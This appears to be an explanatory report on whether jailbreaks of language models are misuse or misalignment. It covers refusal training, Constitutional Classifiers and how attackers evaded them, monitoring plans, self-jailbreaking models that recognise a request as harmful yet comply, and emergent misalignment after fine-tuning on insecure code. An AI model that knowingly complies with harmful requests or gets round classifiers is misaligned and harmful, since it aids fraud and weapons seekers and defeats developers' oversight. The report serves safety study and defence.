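# Whether jailbreaks count as misuse or misalignment, and which AI safety teams handle them

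## What a jailbreak is and why its label matters

A jailbreak is an input that someone crafts to make an AI model do something harmful that its developer trained it to refuse, such as writing a scam email or giving instructions for a weapon. The models are large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Safety researchers agree that jailbreaks are a problem but disagree about what kind. Because a person is attacking the system, a company can classify a jailbreak as misuse. But the model produces the harmful text, sometimes after writing that the request is harmful, so a jailbreak can also look like a fault in the model's own behavior, which researchers call misalignment.

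Whether jailbreaks are labeled misuse or misalignment may determine which team works on them and what that team counts as success. If so, a poor choice of label could leave part of the problem with nobody working on it. The label may also affect only how jailbreaks are classified.

### Refusal training and its limits

*A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos et al., 2025) describes how developers train a language model in stages. The model first learns to predict the next piece of text across a vast corpus, much of it from the internet, and can pick up biases and toxic habits in the process. Then people score or rank its answers, and the developer trains it towards the answers they preferred, to make it helpful, harmless and honest. Refusal training is the part of this later stage that teaches the model to decline harmful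 requests. It changes how the model tends to respond but leaves most of its abilities in place, so a model that refuses to write a scam letter generally still has the skill to write one.

Jailbreaks exploit that gap, though researchers do not fully understand why particular ones succeed. Peláez-González and colleagues discuss two explanations from earlier work. The first is that the aims of training compete, so a harmful request framed as an educational question can lead the model to put helpfulness ahead of harmlessness. The second is that refusal training covers far fewer topics than the original corpus, so a request can concern something the model knows about but never learned to refuse. They add a third explanation, that in some areas the model saw examples of refusal, but too few, so small changes to the input can stop it from refusing.

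Developers respond with adversarial training, in which they construct attacks themselves and train the model to handle them properly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this a cat-and-mouse game, because developers need examples of a failure before they can train against it, and attackers keep finding new ones. The report cites one initiative that crowd-sourced more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. Success rates had been falling by early 2026, but they remained fairly high. Developers therefore also add system-level safeguards, including classifiers (smaller models that check inputs and outputs), account bans and identity checks. Jailbreak robustness means how hard it is to get harmful help from the model, or from the whole system around it, and the two can differ a good deal.

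People often confuse jailbreaks with prompt injection. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* describes prompt injection as an attack in which a third party, neither the user nor the AI, slips malicious instructions into the conversation, for instance through a web page that the model reads. Blue41, a site at the Belgian university KU Leuven, gives the example of a job applicant who hides an instruction in a résumé so that the employer's screening model will pass it. The employer is both the user and the victim. The terms overlap because prompt injection is a method that can serve an attacker's goal of jailbreaking a model. But the dispute over whether jailbreaks are misuse or misalignment is about cases where the user is the attacker and gets something the developer has forbidden.

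### One case, two labels

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to write a message that tricks an elderly person into handing over money, and the model refuses. The user tries again with a jailbreak. This time the model writes in its chain of thought, the written reasoning that many models produce before they answer, that the plan is fraud against a vulnerable person, but it drafts the message anyway.

Misuse is when a person intentionally uses an AI system to cause harm, against the developer's intent. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, defines misalignment as when an AI system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent. A mistake is harm that an AI system causes unknowingly.

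The fraud case meets the definition of misuse because the user means to rob someone and the developer does not want its product to help. It also seems to meet the definition of misalignment. The refusal training is good evidence of what the developer intended, the message is harmful, and the model had written the word "fraud" in its own reasoning. A case can meet both definitions. Shah and colleagues, who list these areas alongside a fourth for harms in which no single agent is at fault, call them "neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive".

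Part of the reason is that "misuse" describes what the user does, while "misalignment" and "mistake" describe the model. If the user's story had fooled the model into treating the message as part of a fraud-awareness class, the user would be just as guilty of misuse, but the model would have made a mistake. Recording both cases only as "misuse" would hide whether the model saw the harm. This report calls the case in which it does "knowing compliance": a model carries out a harmful request although it recognises, in some testable sense, that the request is harmful and that its developer does not want it done. It is hard to decide what would count as such a test, and a sentence in a chain of thought is not enough to prove recognition.

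The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "misalignment" more broadly, for any propensity of an AI to use its capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions, values or norms. The humans may be developers, users or society at large. By this definition, a habit of helping fraudsters counts as misalignment whether or not the model notices the fraud. Whether the model in the example was misaligned also depends on whose intentions are meant, because it did exactly what its user wanted.

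The fraud half of the example is well documented. Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, sent 40 requests for scam messages aimed at older people to each of six leading models of the time. Some requests were open about their purpose, some were jailbreaks, and some were blunt orders that did not mention a crime. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models were the least likely to help. Each of the other four complied at least 70% of the time with one or more kinds of request. Heiding and Lermen then sent AI-written scam emails to 108 senior volunteers, and 12 of them (11%) clicked on a link. One email that drew clicks came from a Meta model that wrote it without a jailbreak, even though the request said the goal was to scam people for money. The study cites FBI figures in which Americans aged 60 and over reported losing nearly $4.9 billion to online fraud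 in 2024.

The evidence for the other half, the model that writes down what is wrong and goes ahead, comes from studies of reasoning. *HarmThoughts* (2026), a collection of annotated reasoning traces, includes a close parallel in which a user asked a small model for help with a fake passport. The model wrote that making one is a serious offence that can lead to prison, then listed materials and steps. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025) treats this as a recognised type of failure, in which the model identifies a request as highly risky, does not excuse the user's motive, and still answers with a warning attached. It distinguishes this from cases where the model never perceives a risk, which is roughly the line between knowing compliance and a mistake.

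The pattern can also be common. Yong and Bach (2026), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, studied models that learned to reason through extra training on mathematics or code and then began to talk themselves into complying with harmful requests, often by inventing an innocent purpose for the user. In more than 85% of these cases, the model's reasoning had correctly described the request as harmful and illegal. The models were fairly small ones whose weights anyone can download, and no user was attacking them. The result therefore shows that a model can recognize a request as harmful and still comply, but not how often this happens under a real jailbreak of a leading commercial model.

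### The people and rules involved

A safeguards team prevents, detects and responds to harmful use of a publicly available model. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes one such team in detail. The team writes the policy on what users may do, tests new models against it, and runs classifiers that monitor conversations in real time. When a classifier flags something, the team can add instructions that steer the model's answer, stop the answer, warn the user, or ban the account. It also looks for patterns across many accounts and follows hacker forums to learn what attackers are planning.

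An alignment team studies and trains a model's goals, values and conduct. Much of its work concerns cases with no malicious user, such as a model that deceives its overseers. Shah and colleagues describe two lines of defence. Developers first try to train a model that does what they want, which requires good ways of judging its behaviour, including on tasks that people find hard to check. In case that fails, they also limit the model's access and monitor it closely, as a company might do with an employee it does not trust.

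Red teams are staff or outsiders who attack a developer's system to find its weaknesses before others do. Shah and colleagues want them to be separate from the people who build the defences, so that the two groups do not share blind spots. They would also give red teams advantages, such as full knowledge of the defences, to make up for the far greater effort a real attacker may put in.

All of this falls under the developer's safety framework, its published rules for assessing severe risks and deciding which protections a model needs. These frameworks usually require the developer to add protections if a model reaches a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that the developer has specified in advance.

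### Four ways a label could direct work

A label matters in practice only if it changes what people do, and it might do so in at least four places. Each is a hypothesis that could be false even if the others are true. Companies seldom publish how they divide work internally, so some of the evidence has to be indirect.

The label could most obviously affect which team handles a jailbreak. If a developer files the fraud case as misuse, it would go to the safeguards team, which would look into the account, search for others doing the same and tighten its scam classifier. If the developer files it as misalignment, the alignment team would take it and try to find out why the model wrote the message after identifying the fraud. The label wouldn't determine who handles the case if teams don't divide the work this way, and there is some reason to think they don't. Anthropic says its safeguards staff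 bring harmful outputs to the teams that train the model, and that the two groups can work together on changes to training.

Labels could also shape what developers test. Someone who thinks of jailbreaks as misuse mainly wants to know whether the model produced harmful text. Heiding and Lermen measured this with an automated reviewer that read each request and answer, and counted a scam message as compliance even if it carried a disclaimer. This measure is sensible for protecting potential victims, but it doesn't show whether the model recognized the fraud. Yong and Bach could tell only because they had another model review the reasoning as well. That extra step fits most naturally in an alignment audit, which tests a model's propensities (what it tends to do, as opposed to what it is able to do), such as deception, sabotage or willingness to help with harm. If the label does affect testing,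 we should expect jailbreak tests to mostly ignore the model's reasoning, and knowing compliance to be found only in alignment audits, if at all.

The label could also affect what triggers protections. Shah and colleagues explain that Google DeepMind introduces its mitigations against misuse when tests show that a model is capable of enabling severe harm, by which they mean harm on a scale that matters to humanity. The loss of one pensioner's savings falls far below that bar, however clearly the model understood what it was doing. A developer who saw the case as misalignment might instead want protections triggered by evidence that the model knowingly goes along with harm at any scale, on the theory that the same disposition could show itself again when the stakes are higher, though that theory is open to dispute.

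Finally, the label could change what counts as a fix. Suppose a classifier catches the scam message before the user sees it. That solves the problem if the jailbreak counts as misuse, but not if it counts as misalignment, because the model will still write the same message wherever the classifier is missing. Fixing the misalignment would require a model that stops once it recognises the fraud. Yong and Bach report a similar result for one small model, which refused more than 95% of harmful requests after training that included as few as 50 examples of reasoning about safety, though a determined attacker may still get past a model that refuses plain requests. The contrast is not absolute, since Shah and colleagues also count monitoring and access limits among their defences against a misaligned model. Blocking the message helps under either label, but the disagreement is over whether the developer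 needs to do more.

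## The case for filing jailbreaks under misuse

The argument for filing jailbreaks under misuse is that the person who writes one wants to do harm and the developer wants to stop them, so it makes sense to group jailbreaks with other problems that the same defences can address. Shah and colleagues built Google DeepMind's April 2025 scheme on that principle and put jailbreak resistance in their chapter on misuse.

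### How Google DeepMind sorts risks

The scheme divides the ways AI could cause severe harm into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. Structural risks are harms that arise when many people, organisations and AI systems interact, and that nobody could have prevented by changing one person's behaviour or one system's controls. For example, people could gradually lose control as society hands more political and economic responsibility to AI systems.

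Shah and colleagues divide the field by which actor, if any, has bad intent, rather than by subject, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, because defences against bad people differ a good deal from defences against bad AI systems. The adversary is the user in misuse and the AI in misalignment. Mistakes have no adversary, so ordinary safety engineering, such as testing a system and releasing it in stages, should prevent most of the serious ones. Structural risks often call for new norms or institutions that a single company cannot create. Shah and colleagues set mistakes and structural risks aside and concentrate on misuse and misalignment.

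By this test, the fraud case from the previous section is misuse even if the scammer's cover story fools the model completely. The model would be mistaken in the everyday sense, but under the scheme, harm counts as a mistake only if the user neither asked for it nor intended it.

The definition of misalignment relies on a very broad notion of knowing and has no such exclusion, so a case can count as misalignment even when a malicious user is involved. Shah and colleagues expect many real scenarios to mix several areas, and give the example of a misaligned AI that recruits a malicious person to help it smuggle its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) out of the company. For mixed cases, they advise developers to combine the defences from each area involved, and they leave it to future work to find out whether some mixtures need special defences. Anyone who relies on this paper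 to file jailbreaks under misuse should also follow that advice and apply the defences against misalignment if the model knowingly complied.

The misuse chapter covers jailbreaks in section 5.3.2, "Jailbreak resistance". The section comes right after refusal training and right before capability suppression (removing a dangerous ability from the model or making it hard to reach), which is followed by monitoring, access restrictions and protection of the model's weights. Adversarial training, the basic defence against jailbreaks, also appears in the misalignment chapter, so the two chapters overlap. The layout shows which defences Shah and colleagues think belong together, but not which staff at Google DeepMind work on them.

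### Why the defences against misuse fit

A developer can identify human adversaries, charge them money, ban them and report them to the police, though they also adapt when a defence stops them. Shah and colleagues therefore want to make misuse unappealing as well as difficult, and they borrow much of their approach from banks. Banks check customers' identities, look harder at customers with ties to high-risk places, and watch for sudden changes in how someone uses an account. When American customers began splitting large transactions to stay below the $10,000 level at which banks must file a report, legislators made the splitting itself a crime. An AI developer can likewise penalise jailbreak attempts even when they fail.

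The harm a jailbreak can cause also depends on the model's capabilities. A jailbroken model with no useful knowledge of virology is of little help to a bioterrorist, which is why Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework ties protections to capability tests. The same reasoning makes capability suppression attractive, since a jailbreak cannot extract knowledge the model lacks. But the technique is immature. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data means classifying every piece of it, which is expensive and somewhat inaccurate, and researchers dispute whether any method for removing knowledge after training fully works. Shah and colleagues think partial suppression is still worth having when attackers can reach the model only through the developer's own service.

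I think the most persuasive argument for this side is that models may always be possible to fool. Researchers have written more than 9,000 papers on making image classifiers withstand deliberately misleading inputs, and an attacker who can see inside such a classifier can still fool it easily. Shah and colleagues conclude that it may not be possible to train a language model to resist every jailbreak. They also cite evidence that refusal training is shallow, with most of its effect coming from changes to the first few tokens (word fragments) of an answer. If a model can always be fooled, developers can't rely on its good conduct and should put another safeguard between the attacker and the harm.

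A monitor that detects a jailbreak attempt can end the conversation, insert an instruction telling the model to refuse, or pass the user to a weaker model. A permission check can require the user to have passed a review before any dangerous capability becomes available. Simple jailbreaks do not get past such a check, because the model does not decide who gets access.

### Can developers prevent misuse without robust models?

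In a 2023 online post, Aidan O'Gara argued that more safety researchers should work on adversarial robustness, meaning resistance to deliberately misleading inputs. He reasoned that future models might help terrorists build biological weapons, and that a developer who wants to prevent this needs a model that refuses consistently. Monitoring would help, but a monitor is usually another AI model, which attackers can also fool.

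The reply became *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research. Ryan Greenblatt wrote most of it, with contributions from Buck Shlegeris, and posted it in January 2024. It argues that a company could probably manage catastrophic misuse even if its models were no harder to jailbreak than GPT-4 or Claude 2, the leading models of the time. Shah and colleagues later cited it in their misuse chapter when discussing filtering training data, checking users' identities and giving approved users a separate model.

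For biological weapons, the developer would first remove the relevant biology from the main model's training data. Scientists who need that knowledge would use a second model, after showing something like a passport and paying perhaps five times the normal price. The developer would train this second model to refuse questions about bioterrorism, but Greenblatt does not consider that step very important. His plan relies more on a varied group of monitors. Some would see only the question, some only the answer, and some a paraphrase, so an attacker would have to fool all of them at once. Human experts would then read the most suspicious exchanges, perhaps 1% of the total. Anyone they caught seeking a weapon would permanently lose access and face an FBI investigation. People caught attempting a jailbreak would also lose access, which matters because most attackers try many jailbreaks that fail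 before finding one that works.

The monitors need not be very good, and the arithmetic is simple. Suppose an attacker needs 100 answers to make real progress, and the monitors catch each harmful question with a probability of only 5%. The chance of catching the attacker at least once is then

1 − 0.95^100 ≈ 0.994,

or 99.4%. Greenblatt assumes that the developer can afford to have people review one exchange in a thousand, so this catch rate has to hold while the monitors flag only 0.1% of innocent questions. With 200 separate attackers, roughly one would still be expected to get through. Greenblatt's answer is to shut the service down, or tighten it a great deal, once more than three investigations are open.

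The argument depends mainly on two assumptions. The first is that a would-be terrorist needs hundreds of answers rather than a single brilliant one, which Greenblatt says could turn out to be a crux. The second is that each question gives the monitors a separate chance to catch the attacker. An attacker who found one method that reliably fooled both the model and the monitors could ask all 100 questions at little risk, and the 99.4% figure would no longer apply. Greenblatt accepts that the plan would fail in that case. The hope is that bans will stop people before they have experimented enough to find such a method.

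Hacking needs a different plan, because a developer cannot easily remove the skill from a general-purpose model that writes software. Greenblatt argues that because thousands of people already hack for a living, a model that is not vastly better than they are does damage mainly by making hacking cheaper across a huge number of requests. A developer that wanted to keep the damage below $100 million might be able to tolerate as many as 100,000 harmful requests, and could accept much less reliable monitoring than it would need for biology.

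O'Gara agreed that existing monitors could probably meet the 5% standard, but worried that new attacks, especially through images, would make it harder to meet. O'Gara also noted that weak monitors leave more messages for people to review. Paying people $5 an hour to read every message would have cost over $6 a month for each subscriber to a $20 service. Greenblatt agreed that more robust models would help considerably. By the end, the two disagreed mostly about how urgent the research was, and O'Gara observed that nobody had publicly built or tested defences like these.

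In a footnote to the reply, Greenblatt writes that he expects the solutions to misuse and to catastrophic misalignment to be mostly separate in practice, with some interactions. That supports classifying jailbreaks as misuse. But he also says that this style of work transfers well to AI control, the effort to keep a misaligned model from doing damage, so work on the two problems differs more in its aims than in its techniques.

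### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic soon supplied the missing kind of test. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a pair of classifiers that are separate from the model they guard. The developer first writes a "constitution", a plain-language list of what is allowed (a recipe for mustard, for example) and what is forbidden (a recipe for mustard gas). A language model without harmlessness training then generates thousands of questions and answers of both kinds. Software translates and paraphrases them and rewrites them in the style of known jailbreaks, and the developer trains the classifiers on the result. One classifier checks the user's input. The other checks the answer as the model produces it, estimates after each token how likely the full answer is to be harmful, and cuts it off if the estimate rises too high.

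Sharma and colleagues targeted universal jailbreaks, single strategies that work on nearly all the forbidden questions in a field. They reason that a novice who wants a chemical weapon needs detailed help at many steps and cannot tell a good answer from a bad one, so an attack that works only occasionally is of limited use. This is close to Greenblatt's assumption about hundreds of questions. Targeting universal jailbreaks also addresses the weak point in his arithmetic, which would not hold if an attacker had such a reliable method.

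Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 actively participated, spending an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. None of their 113 reports answered all ten with even half the detail that an unprotected model would give. The best reports mostly exploited the grading, by rewording a question until it was nearly innocent or by producing very long answers that happened to score points. However, the prototype was far too strict and would have refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Claude's website.

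An updated version reduced those drawbacks. In automated tests with questions about chemical weapons, jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone and 4.4% of the time with the classifiers in place. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points for ordinary traffic, and more noticeably for harmless chemistry questions. Running costs rose by 23.7%.

The defences did less well in a public trial. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the web page that accompanied the research, reports that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours attacking a protected model in February 2025. The defences held for five days before four participants got through all eight questions, one with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic notes that the trial was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants when an answer was good enough, which a terrorist would have to find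 out in a laboratory, and the company did not repair its classifiers during the trial. Both points are reasonable, and Greenblatt's plan also depends on them, since the trial let people experiment freely without losing their accounts.

In January 2026, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues introduced the next generation of classifiers in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They found that attackers had evaded the older design in two main ways, by scattering a harmful request across innocent-looking material and by having the model disguise its answer. A classifier that sees only one side of the conversation can miss both kinds of attack. Two of the attacks also cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a test of graduate-level science from 74% to 49% and 32%, so a person who evades the filter may get a noticeably worse assistant. Cunningham and colleagues are only partly reassured by this, because the variation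 suggests that someone could find an attack that does less damage to the model's abilities.

Their successor checks the question and answer together, in two stages. The first is a linear probe, a simple formula that scores harmfulness from the model's internal activity as it writes. The probe adds almost no computation because the model has already produced that activity. It passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, a separate language model trained as a classifier, and the system combined the two scores with nearly equal weight. The probe and the classifier tend to make different errors, so together they catch more than either does alone.

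In about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, attackers found one serious weakness and no universal jailbreak. Cunningham and colleagues define a serious weakness as an attack that answers more than five of the eight questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of requests for refusal. It used about a fortieth of the computing power of the team's first attempt at a classifier that reads both sides of a conversation, and Anthropic estimates that it adds roughly 1% to the cost of running the model.

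The savings are easier to trust than the ranking of the designs by robustness. Attackers found two serious weaknesses in that earlier classifier over 226,000 attempts, only one more than was found in the new design. The new design also explains only part of the fall in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05%, because a rebuilt version of the old one reached 0.07%. Participants in the bounty programme found no universal jailbreak for an intermediate version, but experts outside the programme did, with a lot of effort and some automated tools. A bounty shows what its participants could do in the time they had, and a well-funded attacker may have more people and more time.

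### How the defences stand in late 2026

*Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reported on 1 July that a jailbreak technique had prompted the US government to impose export controls. Anthropic brought the models back with a new classifier on Fable 5 that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. This fits the misuse view fairly well, since a protection outside the model dealt with the attack. But the earlier protections had not been enough, and we can't infer from results on one known technique how well the classifier will block the next.

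*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) later described another layer, which Anthropic had been using since June. After each response, the system adds a short instruction asking Claude to assess whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm is involved, whether it refused, and how urgently a person should review the conversation. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation, and the assessments should improve as the models do.

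With Claude Fable 5, self-assessment caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful and 94% of those it ranked as high priority, with false alarms on 1% of harmless ones. These figures measure agreement with another AI system, so they leave out any misuse that both systems missed. A 1% false-alarm rate would be far too high for a filter that refuses requests, but it is more tolerable for one that helps people decide what to review. Zhang and colleagues also report that the method uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified. This is good evidence for adding layers of detection, and it means the older layers had been missing a good deal of misuse.

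So O'Gara's complaint that nobody had tried these defences is out of date. Anthropic now runs several layers of the kind Greenblatt proposed, and their cost no longer looks like an obstacle. But these defences have not eliminated jailbreaks, and Anthropic itself said in 2026 that no AI system on the market had perfectly robust defences.

### What blocking leaves unchanged

The objection, as in the fraud case, is that blocking a message does not make the model any less likely to write it. Sharma and colleagues added classifiers without retraining Claude, so the model itself would still have answered most of the requests the classifiers blocked.

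People who favour the misuse label can grant all of this and reply that the purpose is to prevent harm. A scam message that never leaves the company's servers harms no one, and one that does reach a victim does the same harm whether or not the model was willing to write it. They can also point to evidence about which measures work. Sharma and colleagues tested a sample of prompts from their bounty programme on differently protected versions of the model. The attacks succeeded about 16% of the time with no safety training, 14% with harmlessness training, 2% when the input classifier was added, and 0.5% with both classifiers. The comparison is slightly biased against the training, because participants had written these prompts to get past classifiers and had often watered down the questions to do so. Even so, a developer with a limited budget and a duty to the public would have good reason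 to take the results seriously.

This reply depends on what the outer layers cover, and their coverage is uneven. Anthropic tested its classifiers on weapons capable of mass casualties, where it can justify a dedicated filter and some false refusals, but not on fraud against one elderly person. Self-assessment covers a much wider range of harms, but it runs after the model has responded, so it can help the company find and ban the fraudster but may not stop the first message. Greenblatt says his approach does nothing for models whose weights anyone can download. A user who runs such a model at home can leave out every monitor, and the model's own conduct is then the only protection, unless the user trains that away too.

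The newest defences also suggest that misuse work can't always ignore what goes on inside the model. Anthropic says the probe detects internal patterns that arise before the model has composed its answer and amount to something like "this seems harmful". Self-assessment means asking the model directly for its verdict. Whether either signal counts as knowledge is a hard question, but it hardly matters to a safeguards team. The team can use the signal to block an answer or find an account, and can do that well without asking why the same signal did not lead the model to refuse.

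## The case for filing jailbreaks under misalignment

The argument for the misalignment label focuses on the model rather than the attacker. Developers have spent years training models to refuse to help with obvious harm, but a reworded request can still get that help. Some people conclude that the models never learned the rule their developers meant to teach. *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default*, a forum post, uses this argument to challenge the hope that capable models will easily pick up human values because human writing is full of them.

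### A rule that should have been easy to learn

The argument covers only flagrant requests, such as a recipe for a nerve agent or help with hacking a hospital. These cases fall under a simple rule, which is not to help anyone cause serious, foreseeable harm. The training data contain many examples of this rule, and refusal training reinforces it. Raters don't reward a model for explaining how to make sarin, so the training signal favors following the rule. AI companies also have strong commercial and legal reasons to make sure their models follow it. This value should therefore have been among the easiest for a model to learn.

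Yet models often fail to refuse a harmful request when attackers change its language, tense or format, or build up to it over a long conversation. None of these changes makes the request less harmful, and the author argues that a person who understood the rule would recognize it in any of these forms. So the model must have learned something narrower than the rule, perhaps to refuse requests that look like the ones it saw in training.

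This is an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which a model learns an unintended goal that produces the right behaviour in training but the wrong behaviour when circumstances change. A jailbroken model keeps its skill at chemistry and loses only its tendency to refuse. The author calls this inner misalignment, meaning that the developer rewarded the right behaviour but the model still learned the wrong goal. In outer misalignment, the developer rewards the wrong behaviour.

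The training signal may not have been clean. Jailbreaks may work by setting helpfulness against harmlessness, one of the explanations that Peláez-González and colleagues discuss. If so, the fault lies partly in what the developer rewarded. That would still be misalignment, but outer misalignment, and the remedy would be to change the rewards.

The argument also needs a limit on which inputs count. A commenter quoted in *eliciting bad contexts*, a forum discussion of inputs that make models misbehave, points out that with enough computation someone can find an input that makes any language model write almost anything. If every such input counted, all models would be misaligned and the term would no longer distinguish between them. A reader of the jailbreaking post makes a related point about cryptography, where an attacker who has the password always gets in, so security depends on how hard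 the password is to find. The post's evidence is therefore strongest for attacks that take little effort and are easy to see through, and it weakens as successful attacks take more effort. The author also concedes that a complete solution to jailbreaks would be weak evidence that alignment is easy, though succeeding after years of trial and error wouldn't show that the problem was easy.

The author also argues that some models seem to know the rule and break it anyway, which doesn't fit the view that jailbreaks show a lack of robustness and nothing about values. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) gives a different reason to doubt the contrast between robustness and values. It argues that alignment and robustness are entangled in language models, because nobody can say whether an attack succeeded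 without first deciding how the model ought to behave.

### Gullible models and imperfect ones

Several readers of the post accepted that jailbreaks are worrying but denied that they reveal bad values. One argued that a good agent can be fooled into doing something terrible, as in the novel *Ender's Game*, where a child destroys an alien planet because he thinks the attack is a simulation. Another reader replied that we would still call a person unethical if he let himself be talked into a murder he knew was wrong, and that jailbreaks generally resemble this case more than the novel.

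A third reader disagreed about how jailbreaks work, arguing that many invent circumstances in which helping would be right, such as a bereaved user who already knows the dangerous information and wants to hear it again for comfort. The model believes an absurd story, but its moral decision is reasonable given that story. The attacker's need for an excuse even suggests that the model has absorbed some moral sense.

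This disagreement is partly about how many jailbreaks deceive the model and how many, such as strings of apparent gibberish, contain no claim for it to believe. Nobody in the discussion had counted them, although one participant noted that collections of real jailbreaks would make a count possible. The inner misalignment argument is much more convincing for jailbreaks that leave the model's understanding intact. The post mostly assumes that they do, but researchers can test this by looking at models' internal activity.

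Another reader thought it more accurate to say that jailbreaks show alignment is imperfect, and asked how perfect it needs to be. An imperfect model need not have hostile goals, and the post's argument doesn't require them, since a model that has learned a poor substitute for the rule may have no plans of its own. Without hostile goals, though, the problem is less serious. A jailbroken chatbot that did what a user asked is still misaligned in the broad sense, but someone who worries mainly about AI systems scheming against people learns little from its behavior.

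### Whether the jailbroken model is the same agent

One objector in the discussion argued that it makes no sense to ask whether a language model is aligned. Alignment is a property of an agent with preferences, whereas a language model can play many characters, or personas, with different preferences. Asking whether the whole model is aligned would therefore be like asking whether the human race is left-handed. Developers train the model to play a helpful and harmless assistant by default, and some jailbreaks get it to play a different character. On this view, the assistant is still aligned after such a jailbreak, but another character is answering.

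The author agreed that personas are closer to being agents than the model is, but answered that the model as a whole has to be safe. For alignment by default to hold, it would have to be easy both to train a good persona and to make that persona so dominant that realistic attacks don't dislodge it. Jailbreaks are strong evidence against the second condition and weaker evidence against the first, since some attacks succeed without any change of persona. The objector conceded most of this and pointed to research on keeping models in their default persona as a sign of progress.

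The author's argument about the label is more convincing than the objection, because Shah and colleagues' definition concerns the AI *system*, and a system that switches to a criminal persona on request can meet it. The objection is more useful for diagnosing how jailbreaks work. If a jailbreak works by changing the persona, then training that keeps the model in the assistant persona may do more good than more examples of the assistant refusing.

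### Jailbreaks as a form of human control

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope drew almost the opposite lesson in their 2023 essay "AI is easy to control". They argued that people have far more ways to control AI systems than to control each other, and rejected jailbreaks as a counterexample because "jailbreaks are themselves an AI control method". A developer steers the model through training and a user steers it with a prompt, so a human is in charge even if the user's prompt overrides the developer's training.

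The researcher Sam Marks objected to this in a comment on Byrnes (2023), *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*. He argued that if a developer wants a model that never produces racist text, and a little pressure gets it to produce some, the developer has failed to align it, even if the attacker has aligned it with their own aims. Marks suspected that such failures are partly left over from the model's early training on web text, and thought that removing these leftovers is part of alignment. Another commenter, Noosphere89, defended the essay on the grounds that a human, not the AI itself, has to carry out the jailbreak.

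That defence is weaker now, because the models that Yong and Bach studied reasoned their way out of refusing with no attacker involved. Belrose and Pope still have a point about one kind of risk. For people who fear that an AI system will pursue its own ends against everyone, a model that obeys whoever prompted it last is mildly reassuring. In 2023, *Some quick thoughts on “AI is easy to control”*, another reply to their essay, said that people worried about human extinction did not use jailbreaks as an argument. The jailbreaking post now does. But learning that a terrorist controlled the model would not reassure a developer that has promised the public not to help terrorists.

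### Models that refuse harmful requests but misbehave elsewhere

If harmful compliance were just one symptom of a general defect in a model's values, the symptoms should mostly appear together. The best-known evidence that they can appear separately comes from a 2025 study by Jan Betley and colleagues of what they called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, training it further on a small, specialised set of examples. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI study that extended the work, describes the set as 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. The answers did not warn the user.

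The fine-tuned model then misbehaved on questions that had nothing to do with programming. When asked for its thoughts about humans and AI, it sometimes answered that AI should enslave people. Owain Evans, one of Betley's co-authors, described the controls in a talk, *Emergent Misalignment*. Training on secure code did not produce this effect, and training on insecure code mostly did not either when the user had asked for insecure code and given a reason.

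The team also trained a jailbroken model for comparison, to check whether the insecure-code model was simply jailbroken. According to *"Emergent misalignment" vs "Jailbroken models"*, a short analysis of this research, the jailbroken model's training set was 98% harmless answers and 2% answers that complied with a harmful request. The insecure-code model was more likely than the jailbroken one to refuse harmful requests, and Evans said it refused most of them. Yet it did worse on the broader tests, which covered deception, the pursuit of power and open-ended questions.

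At least one critic has objected that the insecure-code model did barely worse than the jailbroken one on open-ended questions that the team had fixed in advance. Even if that is right, the insecure-code model misbehaved about as much while refusing most harmful requests, so compliance and wider misbehaviour still did not vary together. A more serious limitation is that the "jailbroken" model had been retrained to comply, whereas an ordinary jailbreak changes only the input. The comparison shows that a disposition to comply can exist without much wider misbehaviour, but not that every successful jailbreak prompt exploits such a disposition.

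The controls suggest a reason for the difference. A model that complies with a harmful request acts against its developer's wishes but does what its user wants, while a model that slips a security flaw into someone's program acts against both. Training on the same code has little or no effect on the model's wider conduct when the user in the examples asks for the flaw. So the model may be learning something about whom it serves, and not only whether its output is dangerous.

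Wang and colleagues tested a "helpful-only" version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI had trained to answer every query without training it to refuse any. They asked it 44 questions and counted answers that showed malice towards people or promoted illegal or unethical acts. It scored 7%, and the bad answers were confined to a few narrow areas, such as replies to a vulnerable user. Leaving out refusal training had not made the model generally malicious. Fine-tuning it on bad advice about subjects such as health or car repair made it broadly misaligned, to about the same degree as the ordinary GPT-4o after the same fine-tuning. But under reinforcement learning, where a model learns from scores on its own answers, helpful-only versions of another OpenAI model, o3-mini, became substantially more misaligned than versions with safety training. A lack of refusals may therefore leave a model easier to corrupt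 under some kinds of training.

### Replications and challenges

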